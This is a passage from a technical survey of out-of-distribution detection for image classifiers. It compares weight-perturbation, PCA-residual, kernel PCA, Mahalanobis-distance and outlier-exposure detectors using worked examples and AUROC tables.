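When Granz and colleagues varied δ with the other settings fixed, WeiPer+KLD did best at about δ = 2, and WeiPer+MSP and WeiPer+ReAct did best at about δ = 4. At δ = 4, a tilted copy is 76 degrees from its class vector, which accounts for only 6% of the copy's squared length. Directions can therefore be mostly noise and still improve the score. The noise in each logit at this δ is 0.18 · ‖w_j‖‖z‖, which is still small compared with the top logit of a well-aligned image.

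More repeats raised the median AUROC and reduced the variation between random draws. A lucky draw with few repeats can do better than a typical draw with many, so Granz and colleagues point out that one could redraw the directions several times and keep the best set. Choosing that set would require OOD validation images, and its advantage might not hold for other kinds of OOD data.

The main drawback of more repeats is that they require more memory and computation. With r = 100, the tilted vectors for ResNet-50 contain about 205 million numbers, compared with about two million in the original final layer. On ImageNet, WeiPer+KLD used 121 MiB of additional main memory when scoring images, compared with 19 MiB for the nearest-neighbour detector and 7 MiB for ViM, a detector that combines the logits with a residual. These figures exclude graphics card memory. Scoring took 882 seconds for WeiPer+KLD,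 273 for ViM and 14,507 for the nearest-neighbour detector, which also needed over 20 times as much memory as WeiPer+KLD during set-up.

WeiPer+KLD also needs a reasonable number of training images to compute its average histograms. With 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, its AUROC on near OOD data was 69.46%, below plain MSP. It reached 77.61% with 50,000 images and 80.29% with a million.

Besides r, the detector has six settings to tune, while plain MSP has none: δ, the number of bins, the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and the amount of smoothing for each of the two histograms. The search covered three to five values for each setting, or 3,600 combinations. At the reported 18 seconds per run on CIFAR-10, trying them all would take 18 hours, and each run on ImageNet took up to ten minutes. The tuning also requires OOD images to compute AUROC, whereas simpler detectors need only ID data.

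Granz and colleagues found only one peak for most settings within the range they searched, and concluded that tuning should be easy. But several of the values they chose lie at the edge of that range. On ImageNet, for instance, the best smoothing width for the activations was 40 bins, the largest they tried, so a wider search might have found better settings. With ResNet-50 the histogram had only 100 bins, so this much smoothing removes all but its broadest shape.

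### The weak results for the vision transformer

On ViT-B/16, WeiPer+KLD ranked sixth for near OOD data and eighth for far OOD data. Granz and colleagues blame the shortage of features, which they think makes the histogram of activations noisier because it contains fewer values. They expect the method to do better with wider layers.

The strong results for the wider ResNet-50 fit this explanation, but the two networks differ in much more than width. A narrow layer also can't explain the weak far-OOD results for CIFAR-100, where the network has 512 features for 100 classes.

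The results for other detectors suggest another possibility, that how well the class directions work for OOD detection depends on the network. On near OOD data for ViT-B/16, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction in the feature space, reached an AUROC of 79.04%, compared with 62.41% for the energy score, which uses only the logits. For ResNet-50 the order was reversed, with 55.44% for the Mahalanobis distance and 75.89% for energy. The transformer's features may therefore contain useful information that is missing from its logits. If so, tilting the class vectors would recover little of it.

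### Later comparisons

By 2025, other detectors scored higher than WeiPer+KLD on ImageNet with ResNet-50. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs of 81.36% on near and 96.53% on far OOD data for SCALE, another method that modifies activations, compared with 80.05% and 95.54% for WeiPer+KLD. The paper's own detector, ActSub, scores higher than both.

Of the two near test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, SCALE has an advantage only on SSB-hard. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports an AUROC of 77.35% for SCALE there, while WeiPer+KLD had 74.73%. On NINCO, both have an AUROC of 85.37%, and WeiPer+KLD has the lower FPR95, at 48.67% compared with 51.80%.

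*Perturb and Correct* (2026) also perturbs weights, building an ensemble from one trained network. On CIFAR-10, it reports 91.55% on near and 95.09% on far OOD data, compared with 90.54% and 93.12% for WeiPer+KLD. It used a different version of ResNet-18 and its own trained networks, which may account for some of the difference.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the benchmark. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 post hoc detectors on images from ImageNet-1K's validation set. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Detectors that modify activations or weights, as SCALE does, were the weakest. Even the best combination of network and detector had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

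## Scoring an input by how well the leading components describe it

The detectors in the previous section use an image's projection onto one direction at a time. A detector can also treat the leading components together as a description of familiar images and measure how much of a new feature vector this description leaves out.

### The reconstruction error

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the ID training mean μ from the feature vector z.
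2. Project the result onto the first k principal components. If V is the matrix with these components as its columns, the projection is VVᵀ(z − μ).
3. Subtract the projection and take the length of what is left, the residual.

The reconstruction error is therefore

e(x) = ‖(z − μ) − VVᵀ(z − μ)‖.

A large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. ID features vary mostly along the leading components, so these should describe an ID image well, but they are not fitted to OOD images. The components are perpendicular, so e² is also the sum of the squared coordinates along components k + 1 to K.

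The usual way to choose k is to keep just enough components to explain a fixed share of the ID variance. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give 95% as an example, but in their experiments they set k by hand to keep about 90%. They kept 256 of 2,048 dimensions for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 9 of 512 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The 9 dimensions kept for CIFAR-10 equal C − 1, the dimension of the class subspace.

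A variance rule can keep components outside the class subspace. In the idealised CIFAR-10 example, the first nine components explain 71% of the variance, and each later one adds only about 0.06%. Reaching 90% would take 341 components, most of which would carry no class information.

### Why the error alone often fails

Guan and colleagues computed the error for the ImageNet classifier and four OOD sets: iNaturalist, Textures, and two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places. The errors of ID and OOD images overlapped heavily. To explain this, they rewrote the formula. The centred feature vector, its projection and the residual form a right-angled triangle, so if θ is the angle between the centred vector and its projection,

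e(x) = ‖z − μ‖ sin θ.

The error thus depends on both the direction and the length of the feature vector. ID images have smaller angles, as expected, but their centred feature vectors are longer, and the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose an ID image has a centred vector of length 10, with a part of length 8 inside the leading subspace and a part of length 6 outside it. An OOD image has a vector of length 7.5, with 4.5 inside and 6 outside. The ID vector is at a smaller angle θ to the subspace, with a sin θ of 0.6 compared with 0.8 for the OOD vector. But both images have a reconstruction error of 6, so they get the same score.

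The same thing happens in the idealised CIFAR-10 example if OOD images lie at the overall mean apart from the usual noise. With k = 9, the typical error is 3.88 for both groups, because they differ only inside the class subspace, which the error excludes. Dividing each error by the length of the centred vector gives 0.54 for ID images and 0.99 for OOD images.

Guan and colleagues plotted the angles and lengths separately for ImageNet and found the expected difference in both, for all four OOD sets. They also estimated the average squared length by fitting a skewed distribution to each feature. They took a lower bound for the ID data and an upper bound for each OOD set, which raised the estimated OOD variances by up to 45%. The ID value was still the largest, at 393. A plain average of the squared lengths would answer the question more simply, without assuming a distribution.

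The bounds are still useful beside the results of Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who tested PCA reconstruction error as a detector on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| OOD data | Average squared length (upper bound) | AUROC of the PCA error |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 388 | 87.79% |
| iNaturalist | 370 | 51.98% |
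| SUN | 335 | 44.83% |
| Places | 334 | 45.15% |

The error works well only on Textures, where the OOD features may be nearly as long as the ID features. On SUN and Places, which have the shortest features, it does worse than guessing, perhaps because the difference in length outweighs the difference in angle. The pattern fits this explanation, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the angles also differ between them.

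Guan and colleagues do not explain why ID features are longer. One possible reason, based on the earlier account of training, is that the loss pushes the features of training images outwards but does not act on OOD images in the same way.

### Dividing by length and adding the energy

The remedy that Guan and colleagues propose is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector:

r(x) = e(x) / ‖z‖.

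They divide by the length of z itself, not of z − μ, so r is close to sin θ but not equal to it. The division makes ID errors smaller relative to OOD errors. Guan and colleagues concede that the separation is still weak, and they use r only to adjust other scores. With the energy score, the combination is

D(x) = (1 − r(x)) · (−E(x)).

Two images that both have a negative energy (−E) of 10, with ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, would get scores of 7 and 5. Multiplying the two parts avoids tuning a weight between them, but it assumes that −E is positive. If −E were negative, a larger residual would make the image look more familiar.

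On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this factor raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 86.17% to 88.81% and that of ReAct from 92.95% to 95.78%. ReAct's FPR95 fell from 31.43% to 18.66%. The gain for energy came largely from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.72% to 29.33%. On Places, it fell only slightly, from 64.92% to 64.13%.

The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-34, the factor raised the energy score's AUROC from 93.85% to 94.88%, but FPR95 rose slightly, from 24.71% to 25.19%. Performance declined slowly as k fell, and the method still worked when the kept components preserved only 70% of the feature signal.

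### ViM: the residual as an extra class

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, proposed another way to combine the residual with the logits. They had noticed that some OOD images are easy to identify from the features but hard to identify from the logits, and that for others the reverse is true. Their detector, virtual-logit matching (ViM), adds an imaginary "unknown" class whose logit grows with the residual. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, write out the steps:

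1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the final weights.
2. Apply PCA to the shifted training features without subtracting their mean, and keep the leading components.
3. For a new image, take the residual of z − o, the part outside these components.
4. Multiply the residual's length by a constant α to get the virtual logit. This constant is the sum of the largest logits of the training images divided by the sum of their residual lengths.
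5. Append the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

The shift in the first step absorbs the constants b, so that Wz + b = W(z − o). This equality is exact if the rows of W are linearly independent, which they cannot be in a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes. The constant α puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones so that neither dominates the softmax.

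In the earlier example, one logit is 8 and the other nine are 1. With α = 2, a residual of length 3 gives a virtual logit of 6, and the extra class gets a probability of 11.8%. A residual of length 5 gives a virtual logit of 10 and a probability of 88.0%. The MSP and energy scores would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the original logits.

ViM is in effect a sum of two scores. The ratio of the extra class's probability to that of all the real classes together is exp(α‖residual‖) divided by the sum of the exp(f_i). Taking the logarithm gives

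α‖residual‖ + E(x),

which ranks images in the same order as the probability does. This formula does not divide by length. However, a longer feature vector usually brings larger logits as well as a larger residual, so the energy term offsets part of the length effect.

### NECO: the share inside the leading subspace

The detector in *NECO* measures what the leading components capture instead of what they miss. If P projects onto the first d components, the score is

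NECO(x) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖,

the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the leading subspace. A high value means familiar. This is nearly the same quantity as the ratio r of Guan and colleagues. With the same centring and the same number of components, the squares of the two ratios add up to one, so they would rank all images identically. In the example with vectors of length 10 and 7.5, the NECO score would be 0.8 for the ID image and 0.6 for the OOD image.

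The two papers justify the ratio differently. *NECO* bases its justification on neural collapse and on the claim that the mean of the OOD features becomes perpendicular to the ID class means as training continues. To test this claim, *NECO* tracks the average absolute cosine between the OOD mean and each class mean. For a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this average fell to low values with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, and it fell further for the transformer. A ResNet's features are never negative, so two of its mean vectors can be perpendicular only if no feature is positive in both. A transformer's features can be negative, which may explain part of the difference.

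The paper's theorem then states that the OOD mean has a NECO score of zero. Its proof relies on a lemma that PCA preserves right angles, which isn't true in general. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their projections onto the first axis are identical. The conclusion still holds without the lemma if the leading components lie within the span of the class means, because a vector perpendicular to all the class means projects to zero on that span.

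*NECO* acknowledges that a result about the mean is weak evidence about individual images. If half the OOD images lay at v and the other half at −v, their mean would be zero, but each image could still lie entirely inside the leading subspace. The evidence for individual images comes from plots of the first two components, where OOD images gather around the origin.

In the experiments, the leading subspace was also much larger than the theory suggests. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best results came from using 130 components with CIFAR-100 as OOD data and 250 with SVHN. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, they came from using 150 components with CIFAR-10 and 470 of the 512 with SVHN. With 470 components, the score depends on how little of the feature vector lies in the remaining 42 directions. Good results with such a large subspace do not confirm that the class subspace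 alone is enough.

### Results for ViM and NECO

*NECO* compares both detectors with the energy score and with the length of ViM's residual used alone. The AUROC figures were:

| ID data and network | OOD data | Energy | Residual | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 85.46% | 76.06% | 85.11% | 86.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 93.96% | 90.21% | 94.87% | 95.92% |
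| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 75.25% | 45.99% | 67.61% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 76.40% | 72.52% | 86.13% | 88.57% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Average of five sets | 93.45% | 90.85% | 93.56% | 94.05% |
| ImageNet, SwinV2 | Average of five sets | 73.59% | 73.47% | 77.29% | 80.56% |

The residual was most useful for far OOD data. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the residual to the energy score raised AUROC by 9.7 points on SVHN but lowered it by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. The residual alone was worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Ren and colleagues, who compared the data component by component and found that near OOD data differed from ID data on the leading components but hardly at all on the rest.

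The ImageNet results of Guan and colleagues depend on the OOD set in a similar way. On their ResNet-50, ViM had a higher AUROC than energy on Textures (96.74% versus 85.99%) but a lower one on Places (77.80% versus 82.86%). The averages were almost equal, at 85.83% for ViM and 86.17% for energy.

NECO has the best AUROC in five of the six rows, but the comparison favours it because its number of components was chosen to minimise FPR95 on each OOD test set. *NECO* reports that performance stays fairly stable above a certain number of components and suggests choosing enough to explain 90% of the ID variance, which would not require OOD data.

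For transformers, the score in the table is the ratio multiplied by the largest logit, which *NECO* recommends when the features are hard to interpret directly or are fewer than the classes. Without this factor, the average AUROC for ViT-B/16 was 91.51%, lower than the 92.99% from the largest logit alone. For DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network, the factor raised the average from 60.10% to 77.44%, and most of the score's information came from the logits.

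How a network was trained can matter more than which of these scores is used. On iNaturalist, the energy score had an AUROC of 50.85% with the ResNet-50 that *NECO* used and 89.95% with the one that Guan and colleagues used. The architecture and the OOD dataset are the same, so the two networks were probably trained differently.

### Kernel PCA

A leading subspace is flat, so it contains unfamiliar positions as well as familiar ones, and reconstruction error is zero for both. Suppose the feature vectors of three classes have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. PCA needs both dimensions of the plane to describe them. If an OOD image has a feature vector that points halfway between two of these directions, that vector also lies in the plane, so its reconstruction error is zero, as it is for a perfect example of a class.

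Kernel PCA first maps the features into another space with a nonlinear function Φ and then applies ordinary PCA there. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes two such mappings. The first, CoP, only divides each feature vector by its length before PCA. The second, CoRP, does the same and then applies a mapping that approximates the Gaussian kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²).

This kernel measures the similarity of two vectors. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Inner products in the mapped space equal these similarities, so the reconstruction error there depends on how close an image is to the training images. In the example with three classes and γ = 1, the error is still 0 for an image at one of the class directions, but about 0.88 for the image halfway between two of them.

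Computing the kernel for every pair of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be impractical. CoRP avoids this with random Fourier features. It draws M random directions ω_i and random offsets u_i, and maps a normalised feature vector z to the M values

√(2/M) · cos(ω_i · z + u_i).

The inner product of two mapped vectors approximates the kernel. Random directions work here because the method keeps the result for each direction separate.

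The paper attributes the failure of plain PCA to ID and OOD features that no linear subspace can separate. The results suggest that feature length matters more. Shen and colleagues ran all three versions on the same networks and report these average AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA error | 74.82% | 57.44% |
| CoP (normalised features) | 91.28% | 83.86% |
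| CoRP (normalised features and Gaussian kernel) | 93.80% | 87.53% |

On ImageNet, normalising the features added 26.4 points, while the Gaussian kernel added only 3.7. Normalisation is a nonlinear mapping, but CoP still measures the distance from a flat subspace, so CoP's success supports the explanation based on length and angle. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a Gaussian kernel without normalisation performs very badly, which also fits that explanation.

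Normalisation doesn't remove the dependence on the OOD set. CoRP reached an AUROC of 98.14% on Textures but only 78.91% on Places, below the energy score's 82.86%. Combining the two scores helps with this. Multiplying the energy score by CoRP instead of the ratio r raised the average AUROC from 88.81% to 92.61%. With ReAct, the two products did about equally well, at 95.98% and 95.76%.

Kernel PCA also takes far less time and storage than a nearest-neighbour detector. On ImageNet, CoRP took about 0.09 milliseconds per image and 29 MiB of storage, while the nearest-neighbour detector took about 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB, because it has to keep and search all the training features. The main drawback of kernel PCA is that someone has to choose the kernel and tune its settings by hand.

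### Removing the residual before applying another score

All the scores so far use the residual as evidence. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the opposite approach, in which PCA serves as a filter. They replaced each feature vector with its reconstruction,

ẑ = VVᵀ(z − μ) + μ,

and computed other OOD scores from ẑ. If the trailing components contain mostly noise, removing them should help.

They compared a global version, which uses one PCA for all the training images, with class-wise versions, which fit a separate PCA to each class using that class's own mean. The most successful class-wise version uses the PCA of the class that the network predicts for the image. The networks were VGG-13, a convolutional network (CNN) trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on other images. They trained or fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with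 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

Their measure, AUGRC, averages the risk of undetected failures over all possible thresholds, and lower is better. The clearest improvements were:

| Score | Network | Filter | Reduction in AUGRC | Better / worse comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA reconstruction error | CNN | Predicted class | 38.6 | 32 / 0 |
| PCA reconstruction error | ViT | Predicted class | 11.6 | 26 / 6 |
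| Mahalanobis distance | CNN | Global | 24.1 | 50 / 14 |
| GradNorm | ViT | Predicted class | 5.9 | 25 / 7 |

GradNorm scores an image by the size of a gradient with respect to the final weights. In 70% to 80% of comparisons on the CNNs, global filtering also improved three scores based on the geometry of the features. One of these, CTM, which uses cosine similarity, became significantly worse when the filter used the predicted class.

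Scores based on logits gained much less. On the transformers, global filtering improved energy, MSP and several similar scores by only 0.50 to 0.65. One would expect a small effect when the kept components contain most of the weight span, because removing the rest of z then hardly changes the logits.

The simulation by Ren and colleagues described earlier suggests that the Mahalanobis distance gained so much because filtering removes uninformative components whose noise would otherwise obscure the informative ones.

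For the reconstruction error, class-wise PCA corrects a different problem, which is that the global error misses differences inside the class subspace. The class-wise error instead measures the distance from the predicted class. In the idealised CIFAR-10 example, OOD images near the overall mean had the same global error as ID images, 3.88. With a separate nine-component PCA for each class, the typical error is still about 3.9 for ID images but rises to about 7.1 for OOD images, because the OOD images are far from every class mean.

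Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference between the architectures to neural collapse. The CNNs were close to collapse, so one small subspace could describe all the classes. The fine-tuned transformers were much less collapsed and probably kept variation from their earlier training, which a separate PCA for each class can remove more precisely. They call this explanation exploratory because they did not vary the degree of collapse directly.

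The Mahalanobis distance on CNNs and energy on transformers improved greatly but were still not among the best detectors in any of their settings. GradNorm on transformers, however, was among the best in four settings, up from one.

The same study compared 22 scores without filtering and found that reconstruction errors and residuals were most competitive on the transformers. On those models, kernel PCA was among the best scores in three of the four settings with medium-distance OOD data, and ViM and the residual alone did well on far data. On the CNNs, scores based on logits did best on near data, and scores that compare features with class means, decision boundaries or training examples did best on far data. These findings support the suspicion, raised by WeiPer's weak results on ViT-B/16, that a transformer's features contain useful information missing from its logits.

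### RecOE: a second subspace for outliers

The methods above learn only what ID features look like. Shen and colleagues' detector, RecOE, also learns a subspace for unfamiliar images. It is an outlier exposure method, meaning it fine-tunes a classifier with auxiliary images that stand in for OOD data.

RecOE first divides every feature vector by its length. For each of its two subspaces it then subtracts a separate mean and computes the squared reconstruction error, E_in for the ID subspace and E_aux for the outlier subspace. The score is

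S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x),

so an image counts as familiar if the ID subspace describes it better than the outlier subspace does.

RecOE adjusts the subspaces and the network together by gradient descent, whereas ordinary PCA computes its directions from fixed features. RecOE adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first rewards a small error for each kind of image in its own subspace, the second penalises an error below a margin m in the other subspace, and the third discourages overlap between the subspaces.

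For ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set the margin to 5, but the squared error of a normalised, centred vector can't exceed 4, so the penalty always applies. Apart from a constant, minimising the sum of the first two terms is then the same as raising S for every ID image and lowering it for every outlier, so the training optimises the detection score directly.

Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary data for CIFAR-10 and part of the larger ImageNet-21K collection for ImageNet-1K. The results, averaged over the OOD test sets, were:

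| Detector | Uses auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP | No | 93.80% | 31.82% | 87.53% | 48.60% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 95.90% | 19.56% | 88.14% | 49.54% |
| Standard outlier exposure | Yes | 97.53% | 13.76% | 81.58% | 61.94% |
| RecOE | Yes | 98.68% | 4.36% | 91.06% | 36.32% |

Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features. RecOE had the best averages of the detectors compared, and it did especially well where the other reconstruction scores perform poorly. Its AUROC was 91.29% on SUN and 85.74% on Places, compared with 83.77% and 78.86% for CoRP. CoRP did better on Textures, with 98.17% compared with 88.80% for RecOE.

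The paper presents the results on SUN and Places as evidence that RecOE works on near-OOD data. But SUN and Places are collections of scenes, and the OpenOOD benchmark uses SSB-hard and NINCO as its near-OOD sets for ImageNet, so the paper's results are not comparable with the near-OOD results in the previous section.

Unlike the other methods in this section, RecOE needs a suitable set of outlier images and permission to retrain the network. Fine-tuning also changes the classifier's predictions. Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.84% to 94.65%, but rose on ImageNet from 68.72% to 75.69%.

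The choice of outliers also matters. In one test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a lower FPR95 than standard outlier exposure (63.57% versus 69.17%) but also a lower AUROC (80.78% versus 85.78%).

Most of RecOE's advantage on ImageNet seems to come from retraining with outliers rather than from the second subspace. A version with only the ID subspace reached an AUROC of 90.58%, 0.48 points below the full method. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the two subspaces, AUROC fell to 88.18%. Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers, reached nearly the same score, 88.14%.

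## What the low-variance components reveal

The reconstruction error gives every trailing component the same weight. But the same deviation is more unusual along a component on which in-distribution images hardly vary, so many detectors divide each coordinate by its spread on those images. Several studies found that, after this scaling, the low-variance components are enough to detect OOD images. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figure by Granz and colleagues, in which the difference between in-distribution and OOD data fades after about ten components.

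### The Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector z from the mean μ is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The inverse has the same eigenvectors as Σ, but its eigenvalues are 1/λ_i instead of λ_i. If y_i = v_i · (z − μ) is the coordinate along component i, the formula becomes

d² = y_1²/λ_1 + … + y_K²/λ_K.

Since λ_i is the variance along component i, each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the mean.

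Suppose familiar images have a standard deviation of 5 along one component and 0.1 along a second. A shift of 3 along the first is 0.6 standard deviations and adds 0.36 to d². A shift of 0.3 along the second is 3 standard deviations and adds 9, which is 25 times as much. Without scaling by the standard deviation, the first shift would add 9 and the second 0.09, so the first would count 100 times as much.

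For new ID images, each term averages about 1 if the variances are accurate. So in the running example with 512 features, the 503 components after the ninth make up about 98% of a typical ID image's squared distance.

Researchers use two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. The class-conditional version, which Lee and colleagues proposed as a detector in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class mean and uses the within-class covariance Σ_W. The marginal version, which Kamoi and Kobayashi introduced, ignores the labels and uses the overall mean and covariance.

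The class-conditional and marginal distances can give opposite results. In the idealised CIFAR-10 example, suppose OOD images lie at the overall mean apart from the usual noise. Each class mean is 6 away and the within-class variance is 0.03, so the class-conditional distance of OOD images increases by about 36/0.03 = 1,200, which easily separates them from ID images. In the marginal distance, the nine leading terms add up to about 9 for ID images and 0.07 for OOD images, and the other terms are the same for both. The OOD images therefore have slightly smaller distances than the ID images, and the AUROC is about 42%. The marginal distance can't detect OOD images that lie in the gap between the classes, so when it works well, it is probably detecting some other difference between OOD and ID images.

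### Detection without the leading components

Kamoi and Kobayashi computed partial Mahalanobis distances, which add up the terms for only some of the components. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Components used | Class-conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05% | 93.94% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09% | – |

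Leaving out the first nine components made almost no difference in either version. Euclidean distance from the mean, which depends mostly on high-variance directions, reached only 89.33%.

The marginal column is the stronger evidence that detection doesn't need the class directions. Its first nine components were enough for 94.1% classification accuracy in the earlier test. The class-conditional version subtracts the class means before PCA, so its components 10 to 512 can still include directions that separate the classes.

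The table doesn't include the nine leading components of the marginal version on their own, so it doesn't rule out that the class directions contain information about SVHN. Both sets of directions probably contain useful information, since the energy score, which uses only the logits, also separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN well.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether this information overlaps by combining the marginal distance with ODIN, a detector that uses the softmax probabilities. For a CIFAR-100 classifier and out-of-distribution images from Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 68.2% with ODIN alone, 74.1% with the marginal distance alone, and 86.3% with both. They did not use Tiny ImageNet to fit the detectors. The gain suggests that the two scores often fail on different images. However, the marginal distance here also used earlier layers of the network, so the gain may not come entirely from the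 penultimate layer.

### Defects in manufactured products

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, found a similar pattern in industrial inspection. They used EfficientNet-B4, a network trained on ImageNet, to compute features for photographs of flawless products and materials in 15 categories. For each category, they fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to these features and used the Mahalanobis distance to find defective items.

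They then kept only the leading or only the trailing components. The table gives the average AUROC for the network's seventh level, which worked best, and for its ninth, the last before the class scores:

| Components kept | Level 7 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Leading, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Leading, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Trailing, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% | 93.3% |
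| Trailing, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% | 86.3% |

At level 7, an average of only about 16 of the 272 components held the last 0.01% of the variance, but they still gave an AUROC of 89.6%. Rippel and colleagues conclude that the low-variance components are the crucial ones for finding defects. "Crucial" is a little strong, because the high-variance components also did well, with an AUROC of 91.3% at level 9 compared with 93.3% for the low-variance ones.

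The study also found that scaling improved the AUROC at level 9. The Euclidean distance from the mean had an AUROC of 83.3%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised this to 87.8%, and the full Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features, reached 93.1%.

However, each covariance matrix describes one kind of product, so its leading components capture differences among flawless examples of that product, not class structure. The results support the general idea that defects are easier to detect along directions in which normal items vary little, but they don't test whether a classifier's class directions contain the OOD signal.

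### Scaling the residual

The same scaling can improve a reconstruction error. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) did this for medical images in *MaRS*. They kept an image network fixed and trained a small network, called an autoencoder, on the ID features. The autoencoder compresses 384 features to 128 numbers and then rebuilds the features from those numbers.

If ẑ is the rebuilt feature vector, the residual is r = z − ẑ. The usual score is the length of r. MaRS instead computes the covariance matrix Σ_r of the residuals of ID images and uses

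S(x) = rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r.

The table compares both scores with Mahalanobis++, the class-conditional distance on normalised features:

| Test | Length of residual | MaRS | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from other devices | 86.48% | 93.43% | 92.56% |
| Tissue images, near OOD | 77.80% | 83.43% | 83.80% |
| Tissue images, far OOD | 99.87% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Chest X-rays of children instead of adults | 92.73% | 94.00% | 93.09% |
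| A different type of skin lesion | 50.90% | 59.24% | 57.24% |

Scaling the residual raised the average AUROC from 81.56% to 86.01%. Both scores use the same residuals, so this gain comes from the scaling alone. The advantage over Mahalanobis++ was only 0.67 points. Di Salvo and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but Mahalanobis++ gives the same result on every run, so their test counted each of its five results three times.

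They also measured where the OOD signal lay in the residual. For each principal component u_i of the ID residuals, they computed

ρ_i = (average of (u_i · r)² for OOD images) / (average of (u_i · r)² for ID images).

A ratio of 1 means that both groups have the same average squared coordinate. The comparison used tissue images as ID data and breast cell images as far OOD data. On average, the ratio was 1.64 times as large on the low-variance components as on those that explained the first 90% of the variance. This supports the view that low-variance components are more useful for telling OOD data from ID data, but the comparison covers only one far OOD set and only the part of the features that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

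### Residuals from the predicted class

Subtracting class means can turn a class direction into a low-variance direction, as in the earlier example with clusters at −3 and +3. *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that subtracts a class mean from the feature vector, applies a PCA of within-class variation shared by all classes, and measures how much of the result lies in the low-variance components that PCA methods usually discard. A second score measures how well this residual aligns with the weight vector of the same class.

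The alignment score would be of little use with an ordinary PCA of a collapsed classifier, because removing the leading components would remove the class subspace and leave a residual almost perpendicular to every class weight. With class-centred features, the discarded components can still contain the class directions. Gul and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong detectors for both convolutional networks and transformers. A gain from this combination would show that low-variance directions are useful, but it would not rule out that the gain comes from class directions among them.

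Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used the residual for the related task of finding images that a classifier gets wrong. They point out that small changes to a feature vector noticeably change MSP only if they have a component along the gradient of MSP at that point. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so small movements in the 767 directions perpendicular to the gradient leave MSP almost unchanged.

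Their detector, CANARY, adds information from the low-variance components:

1. Apply PCA to the features of correctly classified training images and remove the first 512 components. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256.
2. Find the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training residuals of the predicted class.
3. Compare the distance and the MSP with those of correctly classified validation images, and convert each to a value between 0 and 1, where a high value means typical. Call these s_r for the residual and s_m for MSP.
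4. Compute S = w · log s_m + (1 − w) · log s_r, with a weight w chosen on ID validation images.

Suppose w = 0.9 and two images both have s_m = 0.8. The one with s_r = 0.8 scores −0.22, and the one with s_r = 0.05 scores −0.50, the same as an image with 0.61 on both measures. An unusual residual thus lowers the score noticeably even though MSP has nine times the weight.

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of the 385 pairings of network and image set on their main measure, but the improvements were small. The average AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions rose from 85.37% to 85.45% for ViT-B/16 and from 83.18% to 84.06% for EfficientNet-B4, the network where MSP performed worst.

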